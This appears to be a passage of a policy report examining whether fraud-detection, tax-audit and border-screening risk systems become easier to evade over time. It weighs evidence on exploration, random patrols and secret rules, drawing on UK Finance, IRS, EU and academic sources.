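The FraudFox paper reports a visible fall in losses after Amazon introduced the system in one part of its fraud prevention, but doesn't state how large the fall was. It also describes a test on synthetic data with two risk models, one nearly perfect and the other nearly useless, that suddenly swapped accuracy. When the weights given to the two models were fixed, the error jumped and stayed high. FraudFox, which updates the weights, recovered, and did so faster when it relied less on old data. The test shows that tuning can help after an abrupt change, but it included no attacker who responded to the updates.

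Forgetting old data quickly is risky when attackers do respond, because they can return to old tricks, as the spammers did in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues. Lunghi and colleagues add that when recent data count for more, an attacker needs fewer planted transactions to poison the model. They still think poisoning is very difficult in practice, because payment systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough of their own.

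The IRS has moved away from training on past outcomes. It trains its newer models on current tax returns to find unusual relationships between the entries, without using labels that show which earlier returns proved false. The model for individual returns learns from all of that year's returns except those with suspected identity theft. Because this model doesn't learn from the agency's past detections, the fourth premise doesn't apply to it.

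TIGTA regards this as a weakness and recommends using audit results to refine the models. It suggests, for example, that the model stop recommending items that consistently lead to no extra tax. This could start a feedback loop, because taxpayers might begin to abuse an item once auditors stopped checking it, and no new audits would reveal the change. TIGTA also suggests that the IRS look at productive items that auditors added themselves, and compare the auditors' choices with the model's. This would offer some protection because the auditors' judgement would serve as a form of exploration, although it would only cover returns that the agency had already decided to audit.

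The DIF score depends on random audits from the IRS's National Research Program, which give a statistically valid picture of how well different groups comply with the law. Because the program doesn't choose returns by their risk score, it can find errors that the score misses. Random selection largely avoids the problem of selective labels, though an auditor may still overlook well-hidden income.

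TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the IRS still used the score and that the score still depended on these audits, but the IRS has since had fewer people to maintain its models. GAO reports that the IRS's research group, which also runs the random audits, lost 63 employees who had worked at least part-time on AI. The IRS is also getting less data from ordinary audits. Kiplinger reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell by about two thirds, from 6,786 in fiscal year 2025 to 2,264 in 2026.

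Missing data also limits the IRS's fraud filters. The filters helped prevent about $7 billion in losses to identity theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* (2026). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration wants Congress to move a 31 March filing deadline earlier so that the IRS gets data sooner, which the IRS estimates could protect another $944 million through 2034.

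### Whether attackers succeed more often

If tuned systems grow steadily weaker, fraud losses should rise faster than payments. The table shows UK Finance's figures for ten years of British card fraud. The share stopped is the value of prevented fraud divided by the sum of prevented fraud and losses.

| Year | Share of attempted card fraud stopped | Loss per £100 spent | Successful frauds | Average loss |
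|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 61% | 8.4p | 1.8 million | £339 |
| 2018 | 63% | 7.0p | 2.6 million | £256 |
| 2021 | 65% | 6.3p | 2.8 million | £186 |
| 2024 | 67% | 6.0p | 3.4 million | £174 |
| 2025 | 69% | 5.7p | 3.8 million | £158 |

Banks stopped a growing share of attempted fraud by value, and losses fell by about a third relative to spending. This fits the defenders' view that frequent retraining and several layers of checks can keep them ahead of attackers. The figures don't show how much the risk models contributed, because banks also introduced one-time passcodes and other security measures during these years. The share stopped may also be overstated, since a thief who succeeds on the third attempt at a £500 purchase could add £1,000 to the total for prevented fraud.

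The number of successful frauds more than doubled, which gives some support to the other side. People make far more card payments than in 2016, so the success rate per payment may not have risen. But frauds also became smaller, as one would expect if thieves had learned that small purchases attract less scrutiny, which would be true under Amazon's formula. UK Finance attributes the fall in average losses to passcodes and stronger authentication, which criminals still get around by tricking customers into revealing their codes.

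Some fraud has moved out of these figures. Losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised payments fell from £784 million to £703 million. The total rose by 6% in five years, before inflation. Among the payments victims were tricked into making, scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient declined, and UK Finance says checks on the recipient's name can help catch them. Scams in which the victim intends to pay the recipient, but is deceived by a fake seller, investment firm or lover, reached record levels. Criminals are evidently adapting, but mostly by choosing frauds that the existing checks don't cover.

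In the European Economic Area, fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments from 2022 to 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. The rate for card payments rose from 0.026% in the first half of 2022 to 0.034% in early 2024, then fell to 0.031%. Three years are too few to show a trend, as both institutions caution.

More recent figures for the euro area are mixed. SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* reports that the value of fraud across the euro area rose by 8% to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, while the number of incidents hardly changed, so the average incident involved more money. Banque de France's *Payments statistics* reports that the total value of non-cash payments rose by 0.8% over the same period and their number by 6.9%. The value of fraud therefore rose by about 7% relative to the value of payments, while the number of incidents fell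 by about 6% relative to the number of payments.

### Payments that risk analysis lets through

European rules normally require banks to apply strong customer authentication, which means asking for two independent proofs of identity, such as a passcode and a fingerprint. Banks may skip this for a remote payment that their risk analysis rates as safe. This exemption covered about 29% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication in 2024.

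If attackers have learned which payments get safe scores, payments exempted from strong authentication should have high fraud rates. For remote card payments made without it, fraud rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.17%, depending on why it was skipped, compared with 0.033% for all card payments. The EBA and ECB say this could suggest that fraudsters target the exemptions. But the overall rate includes payments in shops, where fraud is rarer, so remote payments would look worse even without such targeting.

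The figures for electronic money, such as prepaid balances in an online wallet, allow a somewhat better comparison because most of those payments are remote. Payments exempted from authentication after risk analysis had a fraud rate of 0.142% in 2024, about eight times the overall rate of 0.018%. Attackers may have learned how to look safe, or the companies that use this exemption may handle riskier purchases. To distinguish between these explanations, a regulator could require authentication for a random sample of the exempted payments and compare the sample's fraud rate with that of the rest.

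Audit revenue is even harder to interpret. In the United States, it fell by 35% in fiscal year 2025. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the decline appears to be due to the loss of staff, so it is weak evidence that taxpayers had learned to beat the audit score.

### Models compared with staff and written rules

The comparative version of the argument holds only if these models do worse than the methods they replaced. IRS staff used to choose which returns to audit by going through them by hand. When the model took over this work, the agency moved 14 of those staff to auditing, which managers estimate could bring in an extra $26.1 million a year, or nearly $1.9 million per person. That gain would come from having more auditors, so it doesn't show that the model chooses better than the staff did.

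The IRS also piloted a second model, for choosing which returns to audit. It would produce more tax per hour of audit work, but also more audits that find nothing to correct. Both can happen if the audits find fewer but larger errors. For example, if 80 of 100 audits used to yield $5,000 each and 70 now yield $8,000 each, revenue rises by 40%, but the number of people audited for nothing rises from 20 to 30. As of TIGTA's report, the IRS had not decided whether to use this model.

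TIGTA found that the IRS had tested its models before introducing them but had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they did better than the earlier methods. The IRS agreed to set one up, subject to staffing. Without such checks, neither the IRS nor its critics can show whether the models are better or worse than human selection.

Banks and shops get outcomes faster, but their public evidence mostly compares one kind of model with another. For instance, Butler and colleagues compare FraudFox with the same system without its changing weights. Almeida argues from experience that writing a new rule for each attack eventually makes a large system brittle and hard to maintain, while attackers keep finding ways around the latest rule. He still recommends keeping a few fixed safeguards, such as an alert when the number of declined card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below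 the previous week's figure. Such a drop could mean that attackers have found a weakness, and it would show up long before cardholders complained.

### AI agents and the price of a probe

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, might make probing easier. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin predict that such agents are likely to be the next big boost for criminals, though both companies sell fraud detection tools and so have an interest in the matter. The uses of AI that they describe as already happening are mainly deceptions, such as convincing impersonations and fake faces for opening accounts. British firms in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) likewise describe fraud as becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, though this evidence is anecdotal.

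How much an agent saves depends on how much of a probe's cost is labour. Suppose testing a stolen card costs a thief $10 for the card and $1 for labour. An agent that cuts the labour to 5 cents lowers the total from $11 to $10.05, or by about 9%. If the probe is an online application that costs only the $1 of labour, the same agent lowers the total by 95%. Agents should therefore help attackers most where applications are free and answers are quick, and least where each test uses up a card, a company or a shipment.

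Fake identities could make these systems easier to probe. If criminals can open accounts cheaply with invented people and generated faces, they can get around limits on the number of applications per customer, one of the main defences that Almeida recommends. An AI agent could also plan the probes and fit the surrogate model, which now takes some skill. But it can't make a tax audit start sooner or tell a thief which payments investigators will review tomorrow.

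Official fraud statistics would probably not show an increase in probing. UK Finance counts a case only when someone has lost money. A thousand declined test payments of £1 would therefore add no cases, and would add at most £1,000 to the £1.33 billion of card fraud that banks prevented in 2025. Banks could see such tests in their own records of declined payments and abandoned applications, especially if many came from new accounts and differed from each other in only one detail.

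## Border screening in operation

Border agencies, like customs offices, rarely find out about the cases they miss, so their records mostly cover their own searches, refusals and arrests. Travellers often can't tell whether an officer picked them because of a score, a tip or a broken tail light.

### Driving patterns on American roads

The US Border Patrol collects licence-plate scans from cameras along the Mexican and Canadian borders and far inland. An Associated Press investigation by Tau and Burke (2025), *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, describes how the agency uses the scans. An algorithm flags vehicles according to where they came from, where they went and which road they took. Agents examine the flagged vehicles and may ask local police to stop one. The officer then gives the driver an ordinary reason for the stop, such as speeding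 or the wrong window tint.

Agents treat back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious, and they look for drivers who seem to be avoiding official checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick trip or an odd route.

The Border Patrol chose these criteria itself. One former official compared the system to the hunches that agents used to form in the field about smugglers' vehicles and routes. Past cases have therefore influenced the rules, but Tau and Burke do not report whether the results of stops go back into the algorithm. Retraining on those results might be difficult because police sometimes hide the Border Patrol's part in a stop, which makes it harder to match the result of a search with the flag that led to it. A Texas sheriff's deputy testified to writing "subsequent to prior knowledge" in reports instead of naming the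 source of a tip.

Accounts of the programme's success conflict. A former agent in California said it found contraband 85% of the time once the agent had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on licence-plate patterns alone. After searching a car for more than an hour at the Border Patrol's request and finding nothing, the Texas deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The agent and the deputy may have been counting different kinds of search, and neither figure comes from published records.

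The agency defends its secrecy partly as a way to prevent evasion. In Texas, it argued that releasing records would let people "anticipate weaknesses in a police department" and "avoid detection". It has placed hidden cameras in traffic barrels, and former officials say it proposed dropping criminal charges rather than reveal details about them.

Tau and Burke nevertheless obtained dozens of camera permits from Arizona and Michigan. A photographer who visited more than two dozen of the Arizona sites found most of the equipment still in place. A 2017 policy document had said the agency would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended or the smuggling stopped. Smugglers have more time to find a camera that stays in one place for years.

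The stops can also leak information. In one Texas town, police questioned a delivery driver about a route they knew from plate-reader data. A smuggler who heard such questions could guess that the route had helped prompt the stop, even if the officer gave speeding as the reason.

Without that clue, a smuggler could compare how often police stop different cars. Suppose police stop unflagged drivers on 2% of trips along a highway and flagged drivers on 20%. A smuggler makes ten quick trips in an empty rental car. If the algorithm flags every trip, the chance of at least two stops is 62%, but if it flags none, the chance is less than 2%. Two stops would strongly suggest a flag, but they would not show whether the quick return, the road or the rental car had caused it. The smuggler would need more trips to test each one.

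After the investigation appeared, OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that Senator Ed Markey had written to the agency for details about the plate readers. He was concerned about individual rights and unchecked government power, not about whether smugglers could evade the algorithm.

### Overstays and refusals

The planned European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would screen visa-exempt visitors before they travel. *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, a chapter of the regulation that set up the system, calls the screening rules "an algorithm enabling profiling". The algorithm would compare each application with risk indicators set by officials in a central unit. Those officials would choose the indicators by looking for groups of travellers with abnormal rates of overstaying or of refusal at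 the border. According to the European Parliament's summary of a later decision, they would also look for abnormal rates of refusal of the travel permit itself.

ETIAS isn't running yet, so nobody has been able to probe it. The EU planned to launch it in late 2026 but postponed it indefinitely in August because of technical failures in the Entry/Exit System (Corry, 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*). By mid-October it still had no confirmed launch date (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*).

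The statistics behind the indicators include overstays, which are travellers' actions, and refusals, which are officials' decisions. The Entry/Exit System is meant to record an overstay whether or not an official was suspicious of the traveller. If officials tighten checks on one group, refusals for that group can rise while its overstays fall.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 50 in each group would overstay. Officials examine group A closely and refuse 60 people, half of whom would have overstayed. They examine group B less closely and refuse 20, half of whom would also have overstayed.

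| Group | Refused | Refusal rate | Overstays among those admitted | Overstay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6% | 20 of 940 | 2.1% |
| B | 20 | 2% | 40 of 980 | 4.1% |

The groups were equally risky at the start. An agency that tunes its rules on refusals will conclude that group A is three times as risky and keep concentrating on it. An agency that tunes them on overstays will turn to group B. Neither measure shows the original risk, but the overstay rate at least shows in which group the earlier checks missed more people.

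Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, used a tool that sorted visa applications by risk. Critics argued that refusals fed into later risk ratings for the same nationality, which would create a feedback loop that kept officials focused on the same groups. Privacy International, a campaign group, says that the tool discriminated between nationalities and that the Home Office agreed to withdraw it in 2020 under threat of litigation.

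If the critics were right about the refusals, the tool is a plausible real example of the fourth premise, that tuning narrows a system's attention. It is weaker evidence for the fifth, that attackers succeed more often over time, because the dispute was about unfair treatment and did not establish whether people from low-risk countries had learned to exploit the lighter checks.

### British systems that outsiders cannot classify

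The Home Office has since adopted or tried many other tools. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists systems that prioritise immigration cases, mark possible sham marriages with a red or green light, and assess risk at the border. The Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but many of its complaints about secrecy are based on the Home Office's own replies to information requests.

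The largest risk-ranking project in the list is Cerberus, which combines data on passengers and goods. According to a Home Office procurement notice quoted by Computer Weekly, Cerberus will assess the risk of border movements and then give frontline officers targets. The Home Office's *Cerberus project Accounting Officer Assessment* (2024) puts the cost at £241 million over 16 years, including the older systems that Cerberus will replace. The assessment doesn't explain how Cerberus scores risk. According to Chiusi's report, as quoted in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, the public can't find out whether it uses written rules or machine learning.

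Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the argument about tuning applies to Cerberus. The feedback loop is a risk if the system learns from seizures. If officers write the rules, the system may change only when they revise them.

The Home Office forecasts that by the mid-2030s Cerberus will help officers seize an extra 2.5 tonnes of class A drugs, such as cocaine and heroin, each year. A larger total won't show that smugglers are doing worse, because it could come from either better targeting of a constant flow or growth in the traffic. Suppose officers seize 10 tonnes out of 100 in one year and 12.5 out of 150 in a later year. Seizures have risen by the forecast 2.5 tonnes, but the share seized has fallen from 10% to 8.3%, and the amount that gets through has risen from 90 tonnes to 137.5.

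The Home Office also expects a smaller proportion of officers' searches to be of lawful goods and people. This part of the forecast would be easier to check. The department could test it by publishing how many searches find something, both for targets that Cerberus chose and for those that officers chose themselves.

### The ruling on passenger records

European law limits how far a risk-scoring system may learn on its own when it screens air passengers. Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, with details such as the route and payment method. Under a 2016 EU directive, police units in each country compare these records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". A person has to review any match the computer finds before the authorities act.

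The criteria come partly from past cases. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), quotes the European Commission, which describes them as search rules based on past and ongoing investigations and on intelligence. The Commission's example is a passenger who takes a route that drug traffickers often use, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays in cash.

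In case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU Court of Justice held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". The Court was concerned that such systems are opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked out a particular passenger. That would make the decision hard to review or challenge.

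The Court also requires that the criteria not discriminate, directly or indirectly, that they take account of signs of innocence as well as guilt, and that they produce as few false matches as possible. Police units must document their work, and judges must be able to examine the criteria and the programs that apply them. Like the Court's limit on self-learning systems, these conditions concern passengers' rights and people's ability to check the system. The Court did not base that limit on any claim that attackers find self-learning systems easier to beat.

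The Court considered evasion when it decided which passengers the police may screen. It accepted that the system should cover everyone on flights between the EU and other countries, reasoning that leaving out certain categories of people or areas of origin could let people get around the checks.

Gerards calls the ruling's passage on machine learning ambiguous and reads it as allowing such methods for setting criteria only under very strict conditions. Even on a stricter reading, people may revise the criteria based on new cases, and the directive requires regular reviews. The ruling therefore prohibits unattended retraining, but authorities can still learn from past outcomes.

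Human review of changes to the criteria could help or hinder an attacker. Criteria that wait for review may stay the same for longer, so what an attacker learns about them would stay useful for longer. But an attacker who books a series of clean trips to make a pattern look harmless would also need a reviewer to approve the resulting change. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for passenger records.

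### What travellers can change

These systems use features that differ widely in how easily an attacker can change them.

| Feature | System | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | UK visa tool | Obtain another passport, or recruit someone who has one |
| Quick return from the border | US plate readers | Stay longer |
| Rental car | US plate readers | Use another vehicle |
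| Detour around a checkpoint | US plate readers | Drive through the checkpoint and risk a search |
| Suspicious air route | Passenger records | Fly through another airport |
| Last-minute ticket bought with cash | Passenger records | Book earlier and pay another way |

A person who intends to overstay a visa can do little to change their nationality, but a trafficking group can recruit people whose passports attract less attention. The cell in Carnival Booth similarly picks a member whom the profile does not flag.

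Travel habits usually cost less to change. Suppose a load is worth $20,000 to a smuggler, who would lose $40,000 if caught. If a same-day return trip carries a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected gain is

0.7 × $20,000 − 0.3 × $40,000 = $2,000

If three nights in a hotel cost $300 and cut the chance to 15%, the expected gain rises to

0.85 × $20,000 − 0.15 × $40,000 − $300 = $10,700

An algorithm that relied on quick returns would lose much of its value against smugglers who knew about it, but it would still flag honest people who had gone to the border for a short visit.

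Detours around checkpoints are harder to give up, because smugglers make them to avoid a search. Suppose agents catch 20% of loads at a checkpoint but only 2% on a back road without cameras, so the detour lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. If cameras lead to enough stops to catch 15% of loads on the back road, the detour lowers the risk by only 5 points. Smugglers may know about both the checkpoint and the cameras and still have no easy way around them. The screeners' advantage depends on cameras covering the other routes too, since an unwatched third road would restore most of the smugglers' original gain.

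Booking habits fall somewhere between these cases. Booking a flight earlier is easy, but it gives the authorities more time to look at the booking. Paying by card leaves a record, unless the card belongs to someone else. The CJEU judgment mentions a network that brought drugs into Europe using couriers who were victims of trafficking and whose tickets were bought with stolen credit cards. Organised groups can therefore change both the traveller and the method of payment, though the case doesn't show that this network did so to beat a risk score.

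### Smugglers who change routes

The evidence that smugglers adapt is much stronger for physical routes than for risk scores. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates cocaine traffic through Central America and compares the simulation with records of known shipments from 2000 to 2014.

In each simulated month, trafficking organisations choose which places to send cocaine through, based on expected profit and earlier losses. The enforcement agencies, which the model treats as one force, independently send patrols to the parts of the network where they think a seizure is most likely. If a patrol meets a shipment, it seizes the whole load. The traffickers at both ends of the link where the shipment was seized then raise their estimate of the risk, and the organisation may spread its traffic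 over more places.

Direct routes to the north of the region are the most profitable at first because fewer middlemen take a share. But these long journeys are also the easiest to intercept. As losses mount, the simulated traffickers switch to shorter, less profitable hops, and the traffic moves south. When it reaches a new area, it starts in one or a few places, then splits among many once seizures begin.

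The records show a similar shift south. The simulated volumes broadly matched the recorded volumes in seven of the eight areas that Magliocca and colleagues examined. They also ran a version in which local traffickers made their own decisions without an organisation coordinating them. In most areas, this version produced traffic that was too small or too late, or none at all. It seems to matter that an organisation can collect news of seizures from its whole network and move traffic accordingly, while a lone smuggler learns only from their own trips and perhaps those of a few acquaintances.

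Magliocca and colleagues argue that trafficking spreads as a natural result of interdiction, not because agencies carry it out badly. They report that the area through which traffickers move cocaine to the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017, and a larger area is harder and more expensive to patrol.

The match with the records supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. They acknowledge that the database is incomplete. Agencies are also more likely to know about shipments where they are looking, so part of the recorded movement could reflect changes in enforcement. Supporters of interdiction also argue that it deters trafficking in particular places and keeps prices higher than they would be in a legal market.

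A change of route can be a partial success for the agency because it can make smuggling less profitable, even if most of the cocaine still gets through. Suppose a load sells for $1 million. The direct route costs $100,000, while a longer chain of middlemen costs $250,000 and carries a 10% risk of seizure. The longer chain has an expected gain of $650,000, so it becomes the better choice once the risk of seizure on the direct route passes 25%. If that risk used to be 5%, the trafficker's expected gain has fallen from $850,000 to $650,000.

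The simulated patrols go where they have recently succeeded, much as a model retrained on seizures would, so the study is relevant to the fourth premise even though the patrols don't use a learned risk score. The comparison with uncoordinated traffickers shows how organisation helps traffickers adapt, but not how much the patrols' tuning adds to the problem. Researchers could measure that by running the same traffickers against patrols that follow past seizures and, separately, against patrols that keep to a fixed mixed schedule.

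### What silence can show

The public accounts of these border systems describe no case of someone reverse-engineering a learned risk score and using it to get past the checks. Smugglers do change routes when they lose shipments, but they can do that without knowing anything about a score.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the scores are safe. A smuggler with a working method has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the agency may not notice, or may notice and keep quiet too. The Border Patrol's reported willingness to drop charges shows how much it values secrecy. Chiusi reports that officials in Britain often cite national security when they refuse information requests, and that in at least one case the authorities pressured a researcher to withdraw published findings.

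Suppose that each time attackers learned a border score, there was only a 5% chance that the public would hear of it. Even if attackers had learned ten scores, the chance of no public report would be

0.95¹⁰ = 60%

If they had learned none, the chance of silence would be 100%. Silence would therefore make the safer explanation only slightly more likely. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, ten cases would almost certainly have produced a report, so silence would be much stronger evidence for it.

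Secrecy also keeps outsiders from examining a system and pointing out its weaknesses, so the agency depends more on its own exploration. Greece used exploration when it tested arrivals for COVID-19.

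## Tests of randomness, secrecy and other countermeasures

If the argument is right, a countermeasure that makes one of its premises false should make a system harder to attack. Agencies and researchers have tried several countermeasures, including exploration, random schedules and secret rules.

### Greece's border tests

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it had far too few COVID-19 tests for everyone who arrived. The government used a system called Eva to choose whom to test. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, giving details such as their age, sex and place of departure. Eva used recent test results to estimate the infection rate for each type of traveller. It then divided the tests between types that looked risky and types for which it had little data.

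In *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) estimate that Greece's border-testing system, Eva, found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. They estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based only on published epidemiological figures would have. Greece didn't run these other policies alongside Eva, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each would have found.

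Eva is evidence that a system can learn from its own past results without narrowing what it checks, as long as it explores. The fourth premise does not hold for such a system. But Eva tested exploration only against drift, because the travellers were not trying to evade the system. Unlike smugglers, who know what is in their containers, people without symptoms usually don't know that they are infected.

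### Shipments the model is unsure about

Kim and colleagues tested exploration in customs, where some importers cheat. They replayed several years of import records from three African countries. A model repeatedly chose shipments to inspect and learned from the results. Inspecting only the most suspicious shipments brought in more revenue at first, but a mixed strategy, which also inspected shipments the model was unsure about, eventually brought in more.

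This result supports the fourth premise, because the model that learned only from the cases it rated most suspicious fell behind. It also shows that exploration can partly correct this. But the importers in the old records couldn't react to the simulated inspections, so the study doesn't show how well exploration works against people who adapt.

Exploration reduces the number of frauds caught. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* notes that in card fraud, the check that labels a case is also the one that catches it, so a check used for learning can't be used on the most suspicious case. Suppose the customs office that finds 40 frauds in its 100 top-ranked shipments each week replaces the 10 lowest-ranked of them with random ones. If those 10 would have contained 2 frauds, the office catches almost 2 fewer frauds a week, a drop of about 5%. But the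 520 random inspections a year should turn up eight or nine frauds that the model had ranked too low.

Exploratory inspections usually catch more fraud when they target uncertain shipments than when they are random. But targeting uncertain shipments can't reveal fraud that the model scores as almost certainly legitimate. If an importer disguises a shipment so well that it scores 0.01, it won't be selected as uncertain, and only a random check is likely to find the fraud.

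Revelas and colleagues show mathematically that always investigating the cases a model rates most likely to be fraudulent can keep it from ever learning the true pattern. They propose picking cases at random, with each case's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. This can find far fewer frauds when fraud is rare. In the customs example, 40% of the top 100 shipments are fraudulent, compared with 1.6% of the other 9,900. The top 100 therefore account for only a fifth of all fraud and would get only 20 of the 100 inspections, so the office would find about 9 frauds a week instead of 40.

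### Tax audits that also measure evasion

The IRS uses random audits to estimate tax evasion and relies mainly on other audits to collect unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. It used results from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, about 15,000 a year. Each simulated method could select 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the results after a one-year delay.

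Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted risk. It picks riskier groups more often, then chooses a return at random within the group. The office therefore knows the chance *pᵢ* that it would audit each return. If an audit finds *rᵢ* in unpaid tax, the office can estimate the total for all returns as

Σ *rᵢ* / *pᵢ*

Suppose an office has 100 high-risk returns and audits half of them, finding $4,000 in each. It also has 900 low-risk returns and audits 1% of them, finding $100 in each. The estimate is

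50 × $4,000 / 0.5 + 9 × $100 / 0.01 = $490,000

or $490 per return. The plain average of the 59 audits would be about $3,400, because most of them were of high-risk returns. The correction has a drawback, though: if one low-risk audit happened to find $10,000, it would add $1 million to the estimate.

The table compares four methods over the nine years. Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied between repeated simulations.

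| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Mostly highest amounts, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

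The first three amounts of tax are too close to tell apart statistically. Exploration therefore cost at most about 5% of revenue, while choosing every return at random cost 71%.

The first row is evidence against the fourth premise. According to that premise, a model that kept choosing the returns it predicted would be most profitable should have become too narrow, but it found at least as much tax as the others. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's own errors and yearly changes in the returns gave it enough variety to learn from. They caution that this variety might not be enough in a larger population. The simulated office could also audit up to 6% of the returns in its pool, about twenty times the share of individual returns that the IRS audited for 2018.

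The same model was much worse at estimating unpaid tax. This matters if taxpayers move their false claims to items that the model does not use, because an office that checks only high-risk returns may not notice that evasion has grown. Adaptive bin sampling removes nearly all the bias, but each estimate is so uncertain that it could easily miss a 20% rise. When bias and spread are combined, the mixed strategy has the smallest typical error, about 10%, compared with 19% for the first method and 31% for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bin sampling for public agencies, because it guarantees an estimate that is right on average.

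The study didn't test attackers, because the taxpayers had filed their returns years earlier. Henderson and colleagues leave open how each way of choosing audits would affect evasion.

### Random patrols at airports and ports

Random schedules are meant to undermine the first premise, that the system treats similar cases alike. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using software called ARMOR to decide where to put checkpoints on its access roads and which terminals to patrol with dogs. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes two later systems that, like ARMOR, are based on the theory of security games. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used IRIS since 2009 to choose flights for its armed officers, and the Coast Guard uses PROTECT to schedule port patrols.

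These systems choose at random, but they give more weight to the targets that matter most. Because the choice is random, patrols will sometimes be away from the most likely target. In the port with two lanes, a team that always watches lane A catches every smuggler who hasn't learned to avoid it. If the team watches lane A only two days in three, it misses a third of those smugglers. Randomizing helps only if enough smugglers would otherwise learn the schedule.

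The published evidence for these systems is thin. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), by researchers who helped build them, reports that Coast Guard patrols became less predictable after PROTECT was introduced, and that the Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in the port without adding boats or crews. The less predictable patrols show that the software worked as designed, but not that attacks became harder. The increase in reported activity could mean that patrols caught a larger share of the same amount of crime, or that crime had increased. In Rajasthan, by contrast, police caught fewer drunk drivers at the fixed checkpoints, partly because drunk drivers had learned to avoid them.

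Terrorism is so rare that a lack of attacks is weak evidence that a patrol schedule works. If an airport faces a 2% chance of an attack each year, it has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. If random patrols halve the yearly risk, that chance rises only to 90%.

*Human-Agent Decision-making* acknowledges that the evaluations could be quite limited and names TRUSTS, which schedules patrols on public transport, as the only system truly evaluated in the field. The researchers tested its schedules in separate field experiments on fare evasion, counter-terrorism and crime. Fare evasion is the easiest of these to study because it happens every day. The clearest evidence that irregular checks work still comes from Rajasthan, where rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents and fixed ones had no clear effect.

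Random checks can also fail if attackers see the result in time to react. A reader quoted in *Randomness at Airport Security* (Schneier, 2007) describes taking kosher meat into Mexico with family through customs, where a random light selected people for searches. When one family member got a red light, someone with a green light carried the bag. If the light turned red for one person in ten, a lone traveller would have a 10% chance of being searched, but a family of four that could always move the bag would lose it only if all four got red lights, a chance of 1 in 10,000. Officers could prevent this by having each person commit to a bag before the result is drawn.

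### When hiding the rule backfires

Secrecy targets the second premise, that attackers see some of the system's decisions. It can keep them from learning the formula, but it can't hide a declined payment or an opened container. A secret rule can also be less accurate than a published one. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* defines the "price of opacity" as the secret rule's error minus the published rule's error when the rule-maker has tried to allow for gaming in both cases. If this difference is positive, publishing the rule is the better policy.

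Suppose that 1,000 loan applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a bank wants to lend to the 400 who score at least 60. Every applicant can raise their score by up to 20 points and will do so if it gets them the loan, so the bank sets the pass mark at 80. If it publishes the mark, everyone who started at 60 or above can reach it, and nobody else can.

Suppose the bank keeps the mark secret and applicants believe it is 70. Those who started between 60 and 70 raise their scores only to 70, while those between 70 and 80 see no need to act. The bank wrongly rejects all 200 of them, so its error rate rises from 0% to 20%.

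Lowering the secret mark to 70 helps only partly. Everyone who started between 50 and 70 now has a score of 70, so the bank has to accept or reject them together. Either choice leads to 100 mistakes, so the price of opacity is still 10 percentage points.

In this example, secrecy hurts the people the bank wants to accept. With fraud, wrong guesses can help the defender, because a smuggler who avoids the wrong port still gets caught. In the Kenyan experiment, the ordinary rule likewise did better when participants couldn't see the formula. The manipulation-robust rule reduced the harm from disclosure by relying less on features people could easily change. This result weakens the third premise.

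### What an organisation can safely disclose

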